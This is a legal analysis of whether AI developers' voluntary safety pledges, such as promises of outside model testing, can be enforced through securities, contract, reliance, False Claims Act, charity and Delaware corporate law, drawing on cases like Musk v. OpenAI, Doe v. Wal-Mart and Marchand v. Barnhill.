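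The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the original filing plays down both the danger of Anthropic's technology and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors about safety, whether they overstate their commitment to it or understate it. If Mowshowitz is right about the second point, Anthropic might therefore face a claim for keeping a promise. Suppose it stopped work on a valuable model because the model's risk crossed an intolerable threshold, as the Seoul text requires, and its shares fell. Shareholders could complain that the company had understated how readily it would sacrifice revenue. Anthropic would point to its public benefit purpose and published policy, and would probably win.

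### The example case and the share price

Suppose the example developer is listed in the United States and its shares trade at $100. It has told investors in its annual report that independent experts test all its major models before release. A newspaper then reveals that nobody outside the company tested the latest one, and the shares fall to $94.

The investors have a good case on falsity, because the annual report describes a practice rather than an intention. They can probably show materiality if large customers require outside testing. Proving intent depends on whether the executives who approved the annual report knew about the missing test. The $6 fall in the share price suggests a loss, but the investors must still show that the news about testing caused the fall, rather than a competitor's new model or a general drop in technology shares.

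The case is weaker if the annual report contains no such sentence and the investors can rely only on the list of pledges on the website. Even if a court accepted that the list describes current practice, the investors would still have to show that it kept the share price higher than it would otherwise have been.

Investors have an even harder case when the statement is generic. Investors sued Goldman Sachs over phrases such as "our clients' interests always come first" after the bank's conflicts of interest became public. In 2023 the Second Circuit refused to let them sue as a class, because the phrases were much vaguer than the news that had moved the share price. "Safety comes first" would have the same problem, but the pledge on outside testing would not, because news that there was no outside test would directly contradict it.

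The investors have no claim for damages if the price doesn't fall, which could easily happen. Shareholders might assume that the model is safe anyway, or even be pleased that the developer released it a few weeks early. A brief fall may not be enough either. Under the 1995 law, damages cannot exceed the difference between what an investor paid and the average price over the 90 days after the truth comes out. If the shares in the example recover and average $100 or more over those 90 days, someone who bought them at $100 gets nothing.

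News of an official investigation is also weak evidence. The Ninth Circuit held in *Loos v. Immersion* (2014) that the announcement of an investigation does not by itself reveal a fraud, since regulators may find nothing. A fall in the share price on the day the FTC demands a developer's testing records would therefore help investors only if it was later revealed that the test was missing.

An accident would probably cause a much larger fall, but it creates a different problem for investors. BP's share price collapsed because of the explosion and the oil spill, not because the market learned about gaps in its safety system. Investors argued that BP had hidden the risk of such a disaster, which then occurred. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), a federal appeals court refused to let those who had bought before the explosion sue as a class on this theory. Only some of them would have bought the shares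 if they had known the true risk, so a single calculation of damages would not work for everyone. Investors who bought after the explosion, when BP was understating the size of the spill, could sue as a class, and BP paid them $175 million.

The example developer's investors would face the same difficulty if its untested model hacked into a hospital. The share price would drop mostly because of lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, and the investors would have to work out how much of the drop was due to the hidden lack of testing.

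Damages under Section 11 are simpler to calculate. Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading, and nobody can recover under Section 11 while the price stays above the offer price of $83. If a serious error in the registration statement came to light and the shares were worth $70 when investors sued, they could claim up to $13 a share. For all 980 million shares, that would be about $12.7 billion. Anthropic could reduce this amount by proving that other events had caused part of the fall.

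### Who would get the money

A successful claim under Rule 10b-5 compensates people who bought shares at an inflated price after the false statement and before the truth came out. In the example, someone who bought 1,000 shares at $100 during that period could recover up to $6,000. Someone who had owned 1,000 shares since before the statement would get nothing, although their shares lost just as much value. If investors bought 200 million shares during the period and still held them, the total could reach $1.2 billion, nearly five times the maximum penalty of $250 million that California might seek if the developer had 100,000 subscribers there.

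The company usually pays investors' claims, with help from its insurers, and executives seldom contribute much of their own money. The company's current shareholders therefore bear much of the cost. Some of them are also claimants, so a pension fund that bought shares both before and during the period covered by the claim would partly be paying itself.

Neither customers nor the people whom the missing test was supposed to protect would get anything from the settlement. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects to a similar imbalance in what companies disclose, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus setting out the risks to everybody else. Such a document would give the public more information, but they could sue over a false one only if the law also gave them that right.

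## Contract, third-party and reliance claims

Consumer and securities law punish a company for misleading people, while contract law enforces the promise itself. A claimant in contract would have to show that the developer in the example case promised outside testing and released the model without it, but not that the developer deceived anyone or never meant to keep its word. The difficulty is showing that the pledge was part of a contract.

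### Whether a government has a contract

American contract law is mostly state case law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, summarised it in 1981 in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which courts often follow. A contract generally needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange for what the other gives. The terms must be definite enough for a court to identify a breach and choose a remedy. The parties don't have to think about the law, but there is usually no contract if they make clear that they don't mean their promises to have legal effect.

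A public announcement can be a contractual offer. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), an English court made a company pay Louisa Carlill the £100 it had advertised as a reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. That advertisement specified what readers had to do to earn the money. The White House pledges of 2023 contain no such condition, so it is hard to see how a government or a user could accept them.

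Consideration is a bigger problem. The government gave the companies publicity and a meeting with the president, and some of them surely hoped that the pledges would head off stricter laws. But a contract based on that hope would have required the government to agree to hold back in return for the pledges, and it declined to. The same White House document said that it would "continue to take executive action and pursue bipartisan legislation". Three months later President Biden did so, ordering the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

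The companies might instead have a contract with each other, since one promise can be consideration for another. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 is the best candidate, because rival companies signed the same document. But its published terms don't make one company's duties depend on another's performance. Competitors who agree to limit what they release also risk an antitrust suit, so their lawyers would deny that there was any such bargain.

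The testing pledge is less likely than most of the others to be too indefinite to enforce, because a developer that used no outside experts has plainly broken it.

### Whether "voluntary" settles the matter

Companies would rely heavily on the word "voluntary", but the word alone proves little, because nearly everyone who signs a contract does so voluntarily. In AGORA's copy of the text, the Seoul signatories "undertake" to act in accordance with "voluntary commitments", which can be read as a free choice to accept a duty.

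The British government's later agreements with AI companies support that reading. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) describes itself as "voluntary, not legally binding", while the Seoul text has only "voluntary". The memorandum's drafters would not have needed both terms if "voluntary" already meant "not legally binding".

A judge would probably find that nobody at the ceremonies for the 2023 pledges and the Joint Commitment thought they were making a contract. The Biden administration called the 2023 pledges a first step toward binding obligations, which implies that they were not binding yet. President Trump's phrase "morally binding" implies much the same about the Joint Commitment, and *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes that commitment's contents as voluntary. The word "voluntary"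 is some evidence that no contract was intended, but the lack of an exchange is better evidence.

### Members of the public as beneficiaries

Even if a court found a contract between the developer and the government, someone outside it might be able to enforce it as a third-party beneficiary only by meeting the test in section 302 of the Restatement. The outsider must be an intended beneficiary, which requires that a right to enforce the promise fit what the parties intended. It isn't enough that the outsider would benefit if the company kept its promise.

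Section 313 adds a special rule for promises to a government to serve the public. A company that breaks such a promise owes members of the public no damages for the resulting harm unless the contract provides for that liability, or the government is itself liable to them and a direct claim would be consistent with the contract and the law authorizing it. The White House pledges provide for no such liability, although outside testing of powerful models would benefit the public and the administration wrote of the companies' duty to "do right by the public". The government is also not generally liable to people hurt by a model it failed to get tested. So if the developer's untested model broke into a clinic's computers, the clinic could not recover its losses this way.

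The rule protects companies from unlimited claims. In *Moch v. Rensselaer Water Company* (1928), a water company had agreed with a city to supply its fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down, allegedly because the water pressure was too low, and New York's highest court held that the owner could not sue under the city's contract. Courts have applied similar reasoning to much smaller groups. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), three companies had taken federal money to train and hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. The California Supreme Court held that residents could not sue over jobs the companies had failed to provide.

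Section 313 is about damages, so a member of the public might instead seek an order requiring the developer to carry out the test. They would still have to satisfy section 302, and the most relevant case on voluntary corporate standards is discouraging.

In 1992 Wal-Mart wrote a code of conduct for its suppliers, covering pay, hours, forced labour and child labour, and put it in its supply contracts. Workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued, alleging that Wal-Mart knew suppliers often broke the code. They claimed that only 8% of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that Wal-Mart pressured inspectors to pass factories that should have failed. They relied on the code's statement that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection".

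In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), the workers lost in the Ninth Circuit. Judge Ronald Gould held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect its suppliers but had not accepted a duty to do so. The inspection clause appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the contract set consequences for a supplier that broke the code but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to monitor. The suppliers did promise certain working conditions, but they made those promises to Wal-Mart, so the workers could not use them to sue Wal-Mart.

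The testing pledge is more strongly worded than Wal-Mart's code because the companies "commit to" a testing regime rather than reserving an option. But like the code, it sets no consequence for a company that does nothing, and that omission was one reason the workers lost. The workers also had an advantage that the public lacks, because everyone agreed that the supply agreements were contracts.

Gould also rejected a related negligence claim. The workers argued that Wal-Mart had undertaken to protect them and therefore had to use reasonable care. He concluded that Wal-Mart had given no such undertaking, and that any inspections it carried out were gratuitous.

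### The website as a contract with users

Users of the example developer's website might argue that the list of commitments there is a contract with them. They could point out that they paid for the service, which satisfies the requirement of consideration. Airline passengers made a similar argument about privacy policies, with little success.

According to Quimbee's *In re Northwest Airlines Privacy Litigation*, Northwest Airlines promised on its website to share "only the relevant information required by" outsiders involved in a customer's travel. It then gave NASA, which was studying airline security, data on millions of passengers from July to September 2001. NASA kept the data for two years.

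In 2004 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim. It held that the privacy statement was not a contract, under the usual rule that "general statements of policy are not contractual" (quoted by the Internet Library). The passengers also could not show that they had read the policy, according to Out-Law News' *Data sharing lawsuit dismissed because privacy policy unread*. The Department of Transportation, which polices deception by airlines, dismissed a complaint by two civil liberties groups over the same promise, so it was less willing than the FTC to act on a broken privacy policy.

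Other courts have been more open to the argument. JetBlue had also passed on passenger data despite promising not to, and the judge assumed that its policy was a contract, even though no passenger claimed to have read it. *When Does a Privacy Policy Breach Support a Breach of Contract Claim*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that this directly contradicted the Northwest ruling. The passengers still lost because they could not show any financial loss from the breach. In *In re American Airlines, Inc., Privacy Litigation*, a third court dismissed a contract claim but let the passengers file a new complaint.

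Chatbot subscribers would face the same two obstacles. Few have read the developer's commitments, and a subscriber whose chatbot works normally has lost little or nothing. A judge might also see a list of pledges to governments as even less like a contract than a privacy policy, which at least describes how the company treats the customer's own data.

A company can reduce the risk that a court will enforce its published policy as a contract by adding a one-sentence disclaimer. A federal court in California refused to enforce Delta's privacy policy as a contract because the policy expressly disclaimed any contractual relationship with customers. Frost Brown Todd's *Do We Have a Contract* advises other businesses to check whether their policies do the same. An AI developer could easily add such a disclaimer to its page of commitments, although readers might then question the purpose of the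 commitments.

### Promissory estoppel and who relied

Promissory estoppel does away with the need for an exchange. Under section 90 of the Restatement, a promise is binding if:

- the company should reasonably have expected it to make someone act or hold back;
- it did have that effect;
- a court can avoid injustice only by enforcing it.

Section 90 also covers reliance by "a third person", so people who weren't at the White House when the companies made their promises might still have a claim. But California courts usually describe the doctrine more narrowly, requiring a clear and unambiguous promise and reliance by the party to whom the company made it.

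The testing pledge in the example is probably clear enough, though the duration clause expresses only an intention. Reliance is harder to establish. The claimant has to show that they did something they would not otherwise have done and suffered a loss as a result.

A business customer has the best claim. For example, a hospital might ask the developer about outside testing and receive a link to the pledges in reply. It might then spend $300,000 connecting the model to its records system, learn that nobody outside the company had tested it, and have to remove it. The developer's answer would make the reliance foreseeable, and the loss would be easy to calculate. But the hospital presumably signed a contract, and business contracts often state that they contain the whole agreement. A court may then hold that the hospital should have insisted on a testing clause. If the contract also caps the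 developer's liability at a year's fees of, say, $60,000, the hospital has a strong reason to argue that its claim lies outside the contract, and the developer has just as strong a reason to dispute that.

An employee could have relied on the developer's testing pledge by giving up another job. In *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004), a California appeals court let a manager who had resigned to accept a job offer that was later broken seek the wages he would have earned in his old job. A safety researcher who left a university for the developer, by contrast, got the job and the salary. If she resigns when she learns that the developer skipped the test, she might claim the income she gave up, but she would need evidence, such as an email from a recruiter, that the pledge rather than the pay had persuaded her to move.

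A rival might say that it delayed its own model for six weeks of outside testing because it trusted the developer to do the same, and that it lost valuable sales as a result. But the rival had probably signed the same pledge and delayed because of its own promise. It would have to show that it would have broken that promise had it known the developer would skip the testing, and few companies would want to prove that in public. The rival might have a stronger claim under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets businesses sue over a competitor's false advertising.

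Governments have arguably relied on the commitments more than anyone else, if they put off regulating because of them. In the closest case, Ypsilanti Township in Michigan gave General Motors tax breaks for its Willow Run car plant after the company had talked about keeping jobs there. When General Motors decided to move the work to Texas, a trial judge ordered it to keep the work at Willow Run. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1993, holding that the company had expressed hopes and expectations rather than made a promise, and that companies seeking tax breaks often make such statements.

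The testing pledge is more definite than anything General Motors said. But Ypsilanti had given up tax revenue, while the Biden administration can hardly claim to have held back on legislation, which it said it would keep pursuing. The British government would have a further problem, because English law generally allows promissory estoppel only as a defense, not as the basis of a lawsuit.

Even a successful claimant might get little. Section 90 lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires", often to what the claimant spent. The hospital could get its $300,000 back, but a judge would be unlikely to order the developer to test its next model.

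### How the Bangladesh Accord became binding

Clothing companies made a voluntary safety pledge that others could enforce. On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed at least 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. Less than three weeks later, two international union federations and the first of about 220 companies signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013).

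No law required companies to join, but those that did took on specific duties for five years. They had to make their suppliers accept inspections by an independent safety inspector and carry out repairs on a mandatory schedule, and ultimately had to stop buying from factories that refused. They also had to help fund the scheme, paying up to $500,000 a year. The inspector published the inspection reports.

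Under clause 5, a committee with three members from each side and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization had to decide a complaint within 21 days. Either party could then take the dispute to "a final and binding arbitration process", and a court in the losing company's home country could enforce the result.

In July and October 2016, two union federations began arbitrations under the Bangladesh Accord against two fashion brands. In the second, they alleged that the brand had not made its factories fix hazards in time. The arbitrators ruled in September 2017 that they could hear both claims, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. IndustriALL, one of the federations, announced that one brand had agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories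 and $300,000 to a fund for workers. The other settlement ensured that the brand's factories would carry out their repairs.

Because of the settlements, the arbitrators never decided whether either brand had broken the Accord, and the brands' names remain secret. The first case took 17 months from filing to settlement, and an AI developer might release several models in that time. The Wal-Mart workers, however, spent almost four years in court and got nothing. The Bangladeshi workers did better mostly because unions acting for them were parties to the agreement, so they didn't have to prove that they were intended beneficiaries.

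The AI pledges have no such counterparty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, finds that AI developers do not have to justify their safety decisions to any forum. An AI accord on the Bangladeshi model would need a counterparty with the money and motive to sue, perhaps a group of large customers, insurers or unions.

An agreement like the Bangladesh Accord would also need willing AI developers. *The Bangladesh Accord* (Dunning, 2018), written by one of the arbitrators, attributes the agreement to a rare combination of a sudden disaster, intense pressure on well-known brands and a well-funded opponent. Even then, most major American brands stayed out because they feared class actions at home. They formed a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which was also a contract but had fewer mandatory duties and no arbitration.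 Most frontier developers are American and face the same courts, so they would probably prefer something like the Alliance.

### Business terms and testing agreements

A developer can also put its safety promises into its customer contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their standard business terms online, but agreements negotiated by large customers are usually private. Standard software terms tend to provide the service "as is" and exclude promises made elsewhere, so a customer who cares about testing has to ask for a clause. A hospital, for example, could require a dated report from a named outside tester before the developer moves it to a new major model. If no report arrived, the hospital would have the right to keep the old model or leave with a refund. Such a clause would settle most of the questions that the White House commitments left open, but only for that customer.

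Britain has published its general agreements with three developers, all carefully written to avoid creating a contract. The memorandum with Google DeepMind, dated December 2025, runs for 36 months and provides for "priority technical access" to frontier models for the UK AI Security Institute. It is not legally binding and creates no financial commitments, and taking part gives Google no advantage in bidding for government work. If Google withheld its next model from the institute, Britain could complain but could not sue on the memorandum. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* also state that they are voluntary and not legally binding. All three are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so there may be unpublished, enforceable contracts on matters such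 as confidentiality.

Less is public about the American agreements. The government's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, by which time the centre had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the agreements let the government evaluate models before release, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. The announcement doesn't include the agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer must submit every model, or what happens if it doesn't.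 The White House also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Even if one of these agreements is binding, the government would have to choose to enforce it. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The agreements could also help a developer defend itself. If the example developer had let CAISI test its model before release, it could argue that government scientists were the independent experts it had promised.

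Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies behind the Joint Commitment have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline makes that promise much easier to check. However, each auditor's contract will presumably be with the company that pays it, so a company that cuts an audit short may owe the auditor a fee but owe the public nothing.

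### Government purchases and the False Claims Act

A developer that sells to the federal government faces a more serious risk under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly or recklessly submits a false claim for federal money, or makes a false statement material to such a claim, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 per claim.

In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Announcements and spending databases list the parties and the amounts, but agencies don't routinely publish full contracts or the technical proposals in which a developer might describe its testing. Anyone can request these documents under the Freedom of Information Act, though the agency may black out commercial secrets.

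A pledge on a website would rarely be enough, because the false statement has to be material, meaning that it matters to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about a clinic that billed a public health programme for treatment by unqualified staff, the Supreme Court called this standard "demanding". If an agency keeps paying in full despite knowing about a breach, that is strong evidence that the breach was not material. The example developer therefore faces little risk of liability if the agency knew that only the developer's own staff had tested the model and still paid in full.

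A developer faces much greater legal risk if it told a government agency that it had kept a commitment when it had not. Suppose its proposal for a $10 million contract falsely states that independent experts tested the model, and the agency would not have bought the model without that assurance. If a court decides that the untested model was worth only $8 million, the agency's loss is $2 million and the developer owes three times that, or $6 million. Twelve monthly invoices could add penalties of up to about $350,000. A promise to test future models is harder to use against the developer, because it was false when made only if the developer didn't mean it. But an invoice for a later, untested model may be a false claim if it implies that the developer is still keeping the promise.

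A former employee of Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, has already used the Act to challenge a company's assurances about security. Brian Markus alleged that Aerojet had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. The company settled for $9 million in 2022 without admitting liability, and Markus received $2.61 million of the settlement.

Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf under the Act and usually keep between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. This could solve the evidence problem in the example case, where outsiders can't see whether a test took place. An employee who knows it didn't would have a financial reason to tell the government and could provide the documents.

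The False Claims Act has less force where the government pays almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their models for $1 for a year. Damages under the Act are three times the government's loss, so they would be at most $3 on such a deal, though the penalty for each false claim would still apply. No case under the Act over an AI safety promise is publicly known, but one may already be under way, because whistleblowers file these cases under seal.

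## Charity and company law

A developer's own constitution may also bind it to safety. A non-profit has a charitable purpose, and an attorney general can sue if the people in charge abandon it. The directors of a business owe it duties, which can include monitoring the risks of its main product. Under either body of law, a claimant does not have to show that anyone heard or relied on the developer's pledges.

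### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

State law makes the attorney general mainly responsible for enforcement against charities, because donors have given their money away and beneficiaries are often too numerous to sue. OpenAI, which began as a Delaware non-profit in 2015, has an unusually large class of beneficiaries because its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as representing "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also supervises OpenAI because it holds charitable assets in the state.

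Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's Supreme Court then allowed trustees and others with a "special interest" in a charity to sue, but not the general public, in order to protect charities from harassment. A ChatGPT user who thinks OpenAI has betrayed its mission therefore can't sue on that ground. Charity law is also little use against Google, Meta or Anthropic, which have always been businesses.

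### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In 2024 OpenAI planned to end its non-profit's control of its for-profit business. Under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, it agreed to leave the non-profit in charge and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring if OpenAI met certain conditions.

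California's conditions are in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Its main safety terms are:

- On safety and security issues, directors of the business may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the non-profit and has an effective right of approval over the business's actions on safety.
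- The committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the business but can attend its board meetings and receive the same information as its directors.
- OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

The last term is no more specific than the vaguest White House pledges. To let the state check compliance with the other terms, OpenAI must make senior staff available to Bonta's office every quarter and report publicly on its mission every year. The non-profit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the business's mission or gives up its sole right to appoint the directors. Delaware obtained similar safety terms.

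Britain's agreements with AI companies are also called memoranda of understanding, but they are expressly non-binding. Under California's memorandum, a San Francisco court will resolve disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Unlike the White House pledges, it is also an exchange, because Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for OpenAI's commitments. If OpenAI's directors traded safety for revenue, the state could sue without showing that OpenAI had misled any customers.

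But most of the terms are about who has power, not how they must use it. The committee can stop a dangerous model, but no term requires it to do so or requires outside testing. The non-profit's control lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board can give up. The 21 days would give Bonta time to go to court, but he has no veto.

Delaware may have secured a commitment that California did not. According to Jennings's announcement, the business will use the principles in the OpenAI Charter to carry out its mission, while California's agreement requires the business to publish the Charter. In the 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. Nobody could have enforced that promise at the time. Jennings could now argue that it is part of a condition OpenAI accepted, although the Charter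 left the details to case-by-case agreements.

San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports critics' fears that the for-profit business could still end up in charge, and notes that the non-profit would hold only about 26% of it. The size of that stake matters less because the non-profit's special shares give it the sole power to appoint the business's directors. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen made a better objection in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two boards can also overlap heavily, since Delaware requires only two of the non-profit's directors to stay off the business's board and allowed a year to arrange this.

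### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued the company and two of his co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, claiming they had promised him that it would remain a non-profit and make its technology open source. If he gave the money on those terms, it might be held in a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use it for the agreed purpose.

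In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, because she considered it a "toss-up" whether the donations had created such a trust (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). But she also said that if they had, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" (Fortune, 2025).

Only two of Musk's 26 claims were left for trial, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). The table shows what happened to the main claims based on OpenAI's founding promises.

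| Claim | Who ended it, and when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Express contract | The judge, May 2025 | The founders' emails did not add up to a contract |
| False advertising under California law | The judge, May 2025 | Musk had helped write the public statements he complained of |
| Breach of directors' duties, on OpenAI's behalf | The judge, May 2025 | Musk had no standing |
| Implied contract | Musk, October 2025 | He had to choose between this and unjust enrichment |
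| Fraud and constructive fraud | Musk, April 2026 | He narrowed the case on the eve of trial |
| Breach of charitable trust; unjust enrichment | The judge, after a jury verdict, May 2026 | He had sued too late |

The ruling on express contract in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) is discouraging for anyone hoping to enforce a public pledge as a contract. Musk had paid tens of millions of dollars and corresponded for years with the people he was suing, which is far more than a member of the public could show.

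Her later ruling was more favourable to donors. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers (2026) held that a donor who attaches a specific purpose to a gift can sue to enforce that purpose, even if the money passed through an intermediary. A gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust. Someone who funded a non-profit laboratory on condition that outsiders test every model could therefore sue if the laboratory released a model without that testing.

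The same order includes an example of evidence that a promise was insincere. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had reassured Musk about the non-profit, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The judge thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intent to deceive. A claimant who alleges that a developer never meant to keep a safety pledge would need similar evidence, and Musk got the notes only through litigation.

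On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had brought both claims too late, so it never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise. He had three years to sue for breach of trust, and The American Bazaar gives the resulting cut-off as 5 August 2021. Musk said he had not discovered the full extent of the change until Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which OpenAI announced in 2023. But Altman had sent him a term sheet for the for-profit company in 2018, and in 2020 Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

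The jury's verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that the appeal might be hard to win, according to Fortune (2026), and appeals courts do usually defer to findings about what someone knew and when. The advisory jury complicates the appeal slightly, because its verdict technically has "no standing" with the higher court, a law professor says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026). The Ninth Circuit would have to review the judge's own findings instead.

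*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) stresses that nobody has decided whether OpenAI strayed from its founding mission. The case also did not test a safety promise. According to *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (Law360, 2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly kept evidence about AI safety out of the trial and said that a case about AI harming humanity might come one day but "that is not this trial". Musk lost because he sued too late, but California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so timing would be much less of a problem for the state.

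### What a public benefit corporation must balance

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's summary of this duty, quoted in Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*, mentions shareholders and the mission but omits the people affected by the company's conduct, such as those a dangerous model might hurt.

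Directors can satisfy this duty fairly easily. They need to be informed, have no conflict of interest, and not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. A board that released a model three weeks early to keep up with a rival would probably meet that standard. OpenAI's directors have less freedom on safety, because their certificate doesn't let them weigh profits against safety.

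The public cannot sue to enforce this balancing duty. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit, and section 367 limits such suits to shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company. If the shares trade on a national exchange, a stake worth $2 million is enough, even if it is less than 2%.

The difference is large for AI companies. Law360 put OpenAI's value at around $852 billion in May 2026, so 2% would be worth about $17 billion, and only the non-profit, Microsoft and a few other very large investors could realistically reach that alone. At a listed company of that size, $2 million in shares would be enough, which many pension funds or a rich campaign group could meet. But investors with millions of dollars in a company seldom complain that it put too much weight on profit.

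### The duty to monitor safety

Directors of any Delaware company, with or without a public benefit purpose, must also make a good-faith effort to learn about serious problems. This rule comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million because of illegal payments to doctors. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's later version of the test, directors are liable if they never tried to set up a system for reporting such problems, or had one and consciously ignored it.

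The shareholder must prove bad faith, not just carelessness. But this claim has two advantages over one about the public benefit balance. Section 367 doesn't apply, so a shareholder with only a few shares can sue on the company's behalf. And a shareholder with a credible suspicion of wrongdoing can demand board minutes and papers before suing, which would help with the lack of evidence about missed safety tests. The rules differ in Texas, where SpaceX, which owns xAI, is incorporated. Listed companies there can set a minimum holding of up to 3% of the shares for this kind of suit.

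For years these claims almost always failed. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed. The case followed a 2015 listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell that killed three people. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, did not discuss food safety regularly and did not require managers to report such warnings. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and held that complying with food regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

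Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. In 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claim proceed on both grounds, the missing oversight system and the ignored warning. The directors' insurers then paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle. None of it went to the victims' families, because the claim belonged to the company.

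An AI developer that sells little except access to its models is in much the same position as Blue Bell. The comparison is weaker for Alphabet or Meta, which still depend heavily on advertising.

### A broken pledge as evidence of bad faith

A published safety commitment would help a shareholder show that the board knew the risk was central to the business. In the Boeing case, a leading director had told reporters that the board had taken certain steps to monitor safety, but according to the complaint it had not. Zurn treated these statements as evidence that directors knew what they should have been doing. A shareholder could also make this argument if a developer's board approved a public promise of outside testing and never asked whether the tests took place.

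But courts usually look for a breach of law. In 2021, the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against Marriott's directors after hackers stole guests' data from the company, and distinguished non-binding industry standards from legal requirements. In 2022, it dismissed a similar suit against SolarWinds' directors, although the full board had apparently not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the company was hacked. A voluntary pledge looks more like the industry standards in the Marriott case than like a food safety law.

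California's frontier AI statute requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A board that knowingly lets the company ignore its framework is therefore letting it break the law, which Delaware courts regard as bad faith even if the directors think it is good for profits. Breaking a pledge that appears only in the White House text remains much weaker evidence of bad faith.

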